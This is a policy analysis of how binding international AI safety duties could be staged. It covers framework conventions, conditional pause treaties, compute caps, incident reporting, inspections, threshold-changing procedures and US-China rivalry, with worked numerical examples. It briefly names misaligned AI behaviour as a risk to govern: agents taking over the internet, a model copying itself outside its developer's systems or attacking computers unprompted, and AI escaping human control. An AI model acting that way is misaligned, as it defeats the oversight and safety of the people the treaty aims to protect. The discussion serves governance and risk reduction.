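Six weeks later, Finland and Norway signed the Paris Call, which leaves outside evaluation largely to the developers' judgement. A government may want a binding treaty and accept a voluntary declaration in the meantime, so this is not necessarily inconsistent. But the Call shows how much weaker the wording became once companies were also signing and everyone had to agree on a text.

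On 23 November, Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026). Unlike the others, his call has a deadline. But a secretary-general cannot oblige governments to negotiate, and Guterres is about to leave office, so his successor would have to press them to meet it.

The calls also leave the hardest choices open. "Binding oversight" could mean an inspector who can stop a training run, or a duty to send an annual report. Governments that support the phrase may disagree sharply once they have to choose. In the talks on autonomous weapons, broad support for a binding instrument has not produced a mandate to negotiate one, which is a reason not to count signatures as agreement on a treaty.

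### Have companies kept their promises?

Companies' AI pledges offer some evidence on how wording affects behaviour, because there are more of them than AI treaties and the first are now several years old. However, the pledges are voluntary, whereas treaties impose duties on states. A company that breaks a pledge may face bad publicity or lose customers, but governments cannot retaliate against it as they might against a state that breaks a treaty.

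In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about keeping these commitments. The average company earned about half of the available points, and the highest scorer, OpenAI, earned 83 per cent.

The companies scored especially low on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The commitment was loose, since it called for investment in security without setting a standard. But the scores measure disclosure, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, so a company that scored zero may still have taken steps to protect its weights.

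In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies made a more specific promise to publish a safety framework, explaining how they would handle severe risks, by the AI summit in France in February 2025. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 of the 20 signatories with a published framework, and anyone could see that the other eight had not published one.

| | White House, model weights | Seoul, safety frameworks |
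|---|---|---|
| Promise | Invest in security | Publish a document by a set date |
| Precision | Low | High on the date, low on the content |
| Result | Average disclosure score of 17% | 12 of 20 companies had published |
| What the result leaves unclear | Whether silence hides good security | Whether the published limits are strict |

The specific promise has the better record, but the two figures measure different things, and publishing a document is much easier than securing a model against spies. The Seoul commitments also let each company decide which risks would be intolerable, so a company could keep its promise by publishing very lenient limits on time.

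Who signs can matter more than the wording. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada's voluntary AI code carried little weight because major frontier developers had not signed it. In Japan, an expert said that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". Non-binding guidance can therefore change what companies do where a government has other ways to put pressure on them. Few governments can put such pressure on a developer based in another country.

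## How could binding AI safety duties be staged?

Governments could begin with a loose convention on AI and add strict rules later, as they did for the ozone layer. They could instead begin with a few exact duties, agree on strict duties that take effect only when a dangerous model appears, or pass national laws and turn them into a treaty afterwards. Loose agreements have usually taken years to produce strict rules, and AI is changing much faster than that, which is a reason to make at least some exact duties binding from the start.

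### A framework with later protocols

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) compares a framework convention on AI with separate treaties on single issues. A framework could coordinate safety, research, technical standards and benefit-sharing, but a very broad one might require almost nothing. The paper therefore recommends a hybrid, with a wide scope but specific duties where states already agree. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that Villalobos and Maas also want the convention to list its likely protocols, set a timetable for negotiating them, and specify from the outset how members will verify compliance. These terms would make it considerably stricter than the Vienna Convention.

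*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a convention with a first protocol on public safety, and calls for governments to adopt both as soon as possible. The protocol could sort AI systems into four tiers. Low-risk AI would face no international rules, and higher-risk AI would need a licence based on common safety standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop extreme-risk AI until adequate safety measures existed. A core group of countries could adopt the protocol first, though it would eventually have to cover everyone.

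The tiers will remain vague until someone defines where each begins, which will probably be the hardest part of the negotiation. The ozone negotiators also hoped to adopt their first protocol with the convention, but adopted only the convention.

### A strict duty with a trigger

Scholefield and colleagues propose a *Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, which would contain its strictest duty from the start but activate it only when a model proves too dangerous. It would work in three steps:

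1. The treaty sets a threshold for the computing power that a developer uses to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations.
2. Above the threshold, national AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) audit the model during development. Other auditors check the developer's security and management.
3. If the institutes find that the model poses an unacceptable risk, member states must ensure that its development pauses.

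This design avoids a second round of negotiation and ratification. Governments may also be more willing to accept a duty to pause if they don't yet know whose model will trigger it.

The third step is the weak point. Unlike the number of operations, "unacceptable risk" is vague, and the science of testing models is immature. Britain's institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. The most intrusive tests need secret information, so an institute may be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. It might then have to halt one of that country's most valuable companies while foreign rivals carried on.

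Scholefield and colleagues partly address this by putting the burden of proof on developers, who must convince the institutes that a model does *not* pose an unacceptable risk. A lack of evidence therefore counts against the developer. But this does not help if an institute is under political pressure to accept the developer's case.

### Limits first, exit terms later

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes reversing the usual order of a framework agreement. A limited group of states would immediately cap the computing power used to train any one model, then work out the conditions for raising the cap. Finke's scenario assumes that China and the members of NATO sign. The cap would slow AI development without stopping it, since better data and algorithms would still improve models.

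Finke compares this with the Vienna Convention, whose members committed to research because they were not yet ready to commit to limits. Finke argues that AI moves too fast for an unrestricted first stage, so the restrictions should come first and the members should postpone only the decision on how to relax them.

The agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

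This default favours governments that want the cap to end. If an extension needs everyone's consent, one government could end the limits by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing to extend. Companies could spend the fifth year preparing for larger training runs. If the cap instead stayed until everyone agreed to raise it, a country that had fallen behind could hold back its rivals indefinitely. Finke suggests that a subset of members could make the decision, which would reduce both risks if governments could agree on the subset.

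A member could also withdraw after "extraordinary events" with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Short notice makes the agreement safer to join but easier to leave. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol even though it had to give a year's notice.

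### National law as a forerunner

The chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable but wants governments to slow it down by law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the details:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
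- Government agencies or licensed organisations test these models, and the government can block their release, training or internal use.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- A waiting period prevents a much more capable model from immediately helping to build its successors.
- The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

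Amodei recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Competition puts a company that waits alone at a disadvantage, which is an argument for a legal duty to wait.

The proposal also makes an exact number depend on a vague phrase, since the wait would apply to a model "with significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones. A company could release ten models in a row, each 5 per cent more capable than the last on some agreed scale, and argue that no single step was significant. Yet the tenth model would be about 63 per cent more capable than the starting point (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). To prevent this, a law would need to measure the change from a fixed baseline.

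National laws can prepare the way for a treaty by showing which rules work, but they can also entrench disagreements. The ozone talks stalled in 1985 partly because the United States and the EEC each wanted the other to adopt its own existing rule. The prospects for an American AI law are also uncertain. Stanton reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University as expecting the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they pass.

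| Design | What binds first | What comes later | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework with protocols | Aims, meetings, reports and perhaps a few specific duties | Most of the limits | The protocol comes late or never |
| Treaty with a trigger | Audits, and a duty to pause dangerous models | The finding that activates the pause | An institute is reluctant to make the finding |
| Limits among a few states | A cap on computing power | Conditions for raising the cap | The cap ends before members agree on them |
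| National law | Duties on companies in one country | A treaty based on the law | Other countries do not follow |

### How long can a framework take?

A hypothetical ten-year example shows how much the choice depends on timing. An ideal agreement, which requires everything necessary and whose members fully comply for all ten years, scores 1.

The first option is a narrow rule that binds immediately. It requires only 30 per cent of what is necessary, and members make 90 per cent of the changes it requires. Its value is

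*0.9 (compliance) × 0.3 (depth) = 0.27*

The second option is a framework that requires nothing at first but has a 60 per cent chance of producing a strict protocol. The protocol would require 80 per cent of what is necessary, and members would make 80 per cent of those changes. If it could bind from the first day, the framework's expected value would be

*0.6 (chance of a protocol) × 0.8 (compliance) × 0.8 (depth) = 0.384*

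But the protocol counts only for the years left after it binds. If it binds after *t* years, the value is 0.384 × (10 − *t*) ÷ 10, which falls to 0.27 when *t* is about 3.0. The framework is therefore the better choice only if its protocol binds within about three years.

All four frameworks that eventually produced a strict protocol took longer than that. The Montreal Protocol entered into force 3.8 years after governments adopted the Vienna Convention, and a delay that long would reduce the framework's value to 0.24. A delay of 7.8 years, which is how long the first European sulphur protocol took, would reduce it to 0.08.

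The result is sensitive to the inputs:

| Change to the example | The protocol must bind within |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 years |
| The chance of a protocol is 90 per cent | 5.3 years |
| The chance of a protocol is 40 per cent | The framework is never better |
| The narrow rule requires only 15 per cent of what is necessary | 6.5 years |
| The narrow rule takes a year to enter into force | 3.7 years |
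| Only the first five years matter | 1.5 years |

A narrow rule that requires very little is thus a poor substitute for a framework with good prospects. The example also leaves out what governments learn while they wait. Scientists discovered the ozone hole in the two years between Vienna and Montreal, which probably led to a better protocol.

Governments can also adopt both the narrow rule and the framework. Suppose the narrow rule binds immediately and a protocol has a 60 per cent chance of replacing it after five years. The first five years contribute 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.135. The second five contribute 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.27) = 0.246, because the narrow rule continues if the protocol fails. The total is about 0.38, compared with 0.27 for the narrow rule alone and 0.19 for the framework alone.

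A narrow rule might satisfy governments and make them less likely to go further. In this example, that effect would have to be extreme to change the result. Even if the chance of a protocol fell from 60 to 10 per cent, the combination would be worth 0.29, still more than either option alone. The more serious risk is that essential countries would refuse to join if the first agreement contained any exact duties.

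### How fast AI is moving

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down on the grounds that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The Straits Times reports that the research organisation METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At double speed, a three-year wait for a protocol would allow as much progress as six years at the earlier rate.

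Amodei's forecast may be wrong, but even a moderate chance that the greatest danger comes early weakens the case for a framework whose protocol binds later. If half of the ten-year risk falls in the first two years, a protocol that binds after two years protects against only the other half, and the framework's value falls from 0.31 to 0.19. The narrow rule is still worth 0.27 because it covers the whole period. A slow but strict protocol is more valuable if the greatest danger comes late.

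### Which clauses should be exact?

A treaty can mix loose and strict clauses, with each taking the form that has worked best for similar duties in the past.

| Clause | Form | Earlier finding that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Exact deadline, with listed events and a general category | Anyone could see which countries had missed the deadline for climate plans |
| Give notice of large training runs | Exact formula, with the threshold in an annex | The CFC formula gives hostile governments the same answer from the same data |
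| Admit inspectors | Exact notice period and right of access | Tankers complied far better once officials could check equipment in port |
| Do not build uncontrollable systems | General prohibition | Lawyers applied general terms to a novel satellite, but mostly did not apply specific ones |
| Thresholds and tests | Annex that members can change by vote | Adjustments to the ozone limits bound every party within months |
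| Negotiate the next protocol | Fixed date | The ozone and climate negotiators both met the dates they had set themselves |

A duty to report "serious incidents" is only as exact as its definition of an incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that the EU's reporting duty depends on a single definition whose scope is uncertain. That uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

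A treaty could list events that must always be reported, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's systems or attacking a computer without being instructed to. A general category could cover other events in which a model causes or nearly causes serious harm. Companies would report to their governments within, say, three days, and governments would report to a secretariat within a week. Amodei notes that the White House has already taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A treaty clause would oblige governments to use it.

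A clause requiring notice of large training runs would need to specify which computing power counts. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ in a model's initial training and 4 × 10²⁵ in later training. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the company must give notice only if both stages count. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about which stages to include. Having one formula for everyone may matter more than which stages it includes.

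Companies that rent out computing power could report how much each customer uses. Inspectors could then compare those reports with the customers' own records. A second, independent record would have been useful when illegal CFC-11 producers did not report what they made. This would not help with a developer that owned its data centres, so the treaty would also need inspections.

**Inspections.** International inspectors already visit nuclear and chemical plants. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examined five security agreements on technologies with both peaceful and military uses, and concluded that inspection powers had been vital to the nuclear and chemical agencies. Large data centres, like the ballast tanks on oil tankers, are expensive, hard to hide and slow to change. What a company does inside one is harder to see, so inspectors would need access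 to its records and staff. Amodei compares the evaluators who would work inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks.

A precisely worded right of inspection can still fail if there are too few inspectors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises an American framework that requires a government test before release but does not let the tester block a model, and allows the company to release it if the test is not finished by a deadline. Suppose companies submit ten models and the agency can finish only four tests on time. The other six could then be released without a completed test and without anyone breaking the rule. A treaty could prevent this by allowing release only after the test is finished.

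### Prohibitions that cover new methods

A ban on one specific way of building a dangerous system would encourage developers to find another. A general ban could forbid anyone to build, "by any method", a system that its operators cannot shut down. The words "by any method" make the rule broader without making it vague. A ban on systems without "adequate human control" would be vague, because a government could call almost any control adequate.

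Canfil's experiment supports using general terms in treaties, but the lawyers who took part had little to lose by advising restraint. A government with a large lead in AI might be less willing than they were to accept a broad reading.

Finke considers bans based on what a system can do, such as copying itself without help or carrying out cyberattacks at a certain level. But nobody has yet defined those levels in a way that developers could not evade. Test results can also be misleading. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues cite, argues that a model that can answer questions about biology is not necessarily dangerous, though one that can't is unlikely to help a novice make a biological weapon. Righetti suggests tests that would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with a model's help.

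Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, an AI treaty could combine the two kinds of rule, with the general ban in its main text and the tests in an annex. A system that showed a listed dangerous ability would need special permission, but passing the tests would not prove that a system was lawful. The members could grant exceptions jointly, as with essential uses of CFCs, so that no state could excuse itself.

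### Thresholds that members can change

The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their lowest thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ for its strictest category, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI required reports above 10²⁶. Critics object that any such threshold soon goes out of date, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power.

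Suppose the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by four-fifths each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 2 × 10²⁵ in a year and 4 × 10²⁴ in two. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would then miss an equally dangerous model. But a threshold that keeps falling will cover more and more ordinary systems, and society may learn to cope with abilities that once seemed alarming. Members may therefore want to raise the threshold at some times and lower it at others.

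How quickly they can do so depends on the procedure:

| Procedure | Example | Who can block a change | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every party must accept | Council of Europe AI convention | Any party | After the last acceptance |
| Consensus | Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and technology exports | Any member | When everyone agrees |
| Vote, with a right to object | Annexes to the ozone and climate conventions | A large minority; objectors can stay out | After six months |
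| Vote that binds everyone | Montreal Protocol adjustments | More than a third of parties, or half of either group of countries | Normally after six months |
| Decision by experts | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | The institutes themselves | When the institutes decide |

Consensus is a poor way to update rules for a fast-moving technology. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia alone has blocked updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists. Even under the chemical weapons treaty, adding novichoks to the lists took about twenty months.

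The ozone procedure is better but may still be too slow. In the example above, the computing power needed would fall by more than half during the six months before an adjustment took effect. Some researchers want governments to revise AI thresholds every couple of months, while another proposal is for an annual meeting in Geneva. Members could shorten the six-month wait to a few weeks, or adopt a schedule of future thresholds that applies unless they vote to change it.

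The United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on a threshold that affects their leading companies. If a vote also needed a majority of the countries with leading developers, and these were only the United States and China, each would have a veto. As a compromise, the treaty could set a range, such as 10²⁴ to 10²⁶, and allow votes only within it. Before joining, governments would then know the strictest limit they could face. But if the computing power needed fell by four-fifths each year, it would drop from the top of the range to the bottom in less than three years, and members would then have to amend the treaty.

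Expert decisions would be faster still, but they would require governments to delegate much more authority. One option is to let the experts lower a threshold for six months in an emergency. The change would then lapse unless the members confirmed it.

### Deadlines, money and trade

The convention should set a date for the next protocol and assign someone to prepare it. Laurens and colleagues found that a written procedure for adding rules had no clear effect on whether governments adopted protocols. In the ozone and climate talks, governments also told particular negotiators what to produce and by when.

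A deadline is stronger if missing it has a consequence. For instance, the interim cap on computing power could fall automatically if governments had not adopted a protocol after two years. Governments that wanted a different arrangement would then have a reason to finish the talks. None of the treaties discussed earlier has done quite this, so its effect is uncertain, and some governments might refuse to join because of it.

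Money could persuade countries without leading AI companies to join a treaty, as the Montreal Protocol's fund helped to bring in China and India. An AI fund could pay for national testing institutes and access to safe models. According to Wasil and colleagues, the nuclear and chemical agencies also support peaceful uses of the technologies they police. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that governments should agree early about how to share the gains from AI, because promises to redistribute wealth are easier to make before anyone has received it.

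A fund would do little to persuade the United States or China, which can pay for their own institutes. Trade measures put more pressure on rich countries. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others in which an international organisation would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. They also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties had been more effective when they concerned trade or finance and contained enforcement mechanisms.

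As with CFCs, such restrictions become more powerful as membership grows. They would have little effect if the main producers of chips and models stayed outside, and members that relied on American or Chinese AI could hurt themselves more than the outsiders. A small group that included the United States or China and the main chip suppliers would be in a much better position.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

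Finke uses an estimate that the United States is about seven months ahead of China in AI. An equal cap on computing power might preserve that lead, which would give China little reason to accept it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will reject any deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to encourage a mutual deal.

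The two sides also disagree about export controls. Amodei wants American AI safety rules paired with strong limits on China's access to chips. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a largely Chinese report co-led by a researcher at the University of Cambridge, lists export controls as an obstacle to cooperation and calls for a framework centred on the UN. A treaty that required either government to give up its position on chips first would probably fail.

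The United States and China could report incidents and give notice of large training runs without slowing down or affecting who is ahead. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that they begin by agreeing on how to define urgent safety concerns and by sharing research. But these duties also require the least change from either government, so success with them would be weak evidence that the two could agree on a cap.

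An agreement between two powers has an advantage over a climate treaty because each side can respond in kind if the other cheats. Morrow found the same reciprocity in the laws of war. But reciprocity also makes the agreement fragile. Russia stopped inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, which had nothing to do with whether the inspections worked.

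### Weak verification

A secret training run would be tempting if nobody could detect it. Scholefield and colleagues rank four ways of checking compliance, from the most feasible to the least:

1. Customs and financial records, which can show where chips have gone.
2. Satellites, infrared images and electricity use, which can reveal large data centres.
3. Inspections of data centres and developers.
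4. Devices in the chips themselves, which could record their location or use but need more research.

The first two methods can find large facilities but can't show what happens inside them. None of the four would easily detect a better algorithm, which might let a developer train a dangerous model on fewer chips. Verifying a computing cap would become less useful as algorithms improved, even if the chip count were perfect.

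Martin and Kelly (2026) argue more optimistically in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development process in ways that auditors can verify. This is most plausible for duties that leave records, such as carrying out a risk assessment or observing a waiting period, and less plausible for a secret military project.

Past agreements have relied on outside sources as well as official inspectors. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then found that Iran had broken its obligations. The agency could only report the breach, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. An AI treaty could protect whistleblowers and let inspectors act on their reports. It would still need governments willing to punish a powerful member.

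Imperfect verification is a reason to match each duty to what outsiders can check and to avoid a very deep first agreement, since Downs and colleagues showed that the temptation to cheat grows with depth. But perfect verification could take longer to develop than the systems the treaty is meant to control.

### A loose treaty as an excuse

Governments could sign a convention on AI, announce that they had dealt with the problem and do nothing more. Companies could then oppose national laws by arguing that an international process was under way. The Mediterranean pollution plan, which Downs and colleagues criticised, shows that governments can reach consensus by removing whatever would have required them to act.

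Some researchers doubt that anything stricter is possible soon. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals to strengthen existing declarations, standards and institutions instead, because treaties take years to negotiate and the United States, China and the EU have different approaches. Supporters hope that non-binding agreements will lead to binding ones. Governments have already signed many non-binding agreements on AI, but none has yet led to negotiations on binding limits.

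If a convention contained a few exact duties from the start, governments would find it harder to use as an excuse, since ignoring those duties would put them in open breach. The convention could also state that members may adopt stricter national laws. If large countries rejected even a duty to report incidents, other governments would learn early that a wide framework was unlikely to produce a cap. They could then start with a smaller group, as European countries did when they wrote the first sulphur protocol without Britain or Poland.
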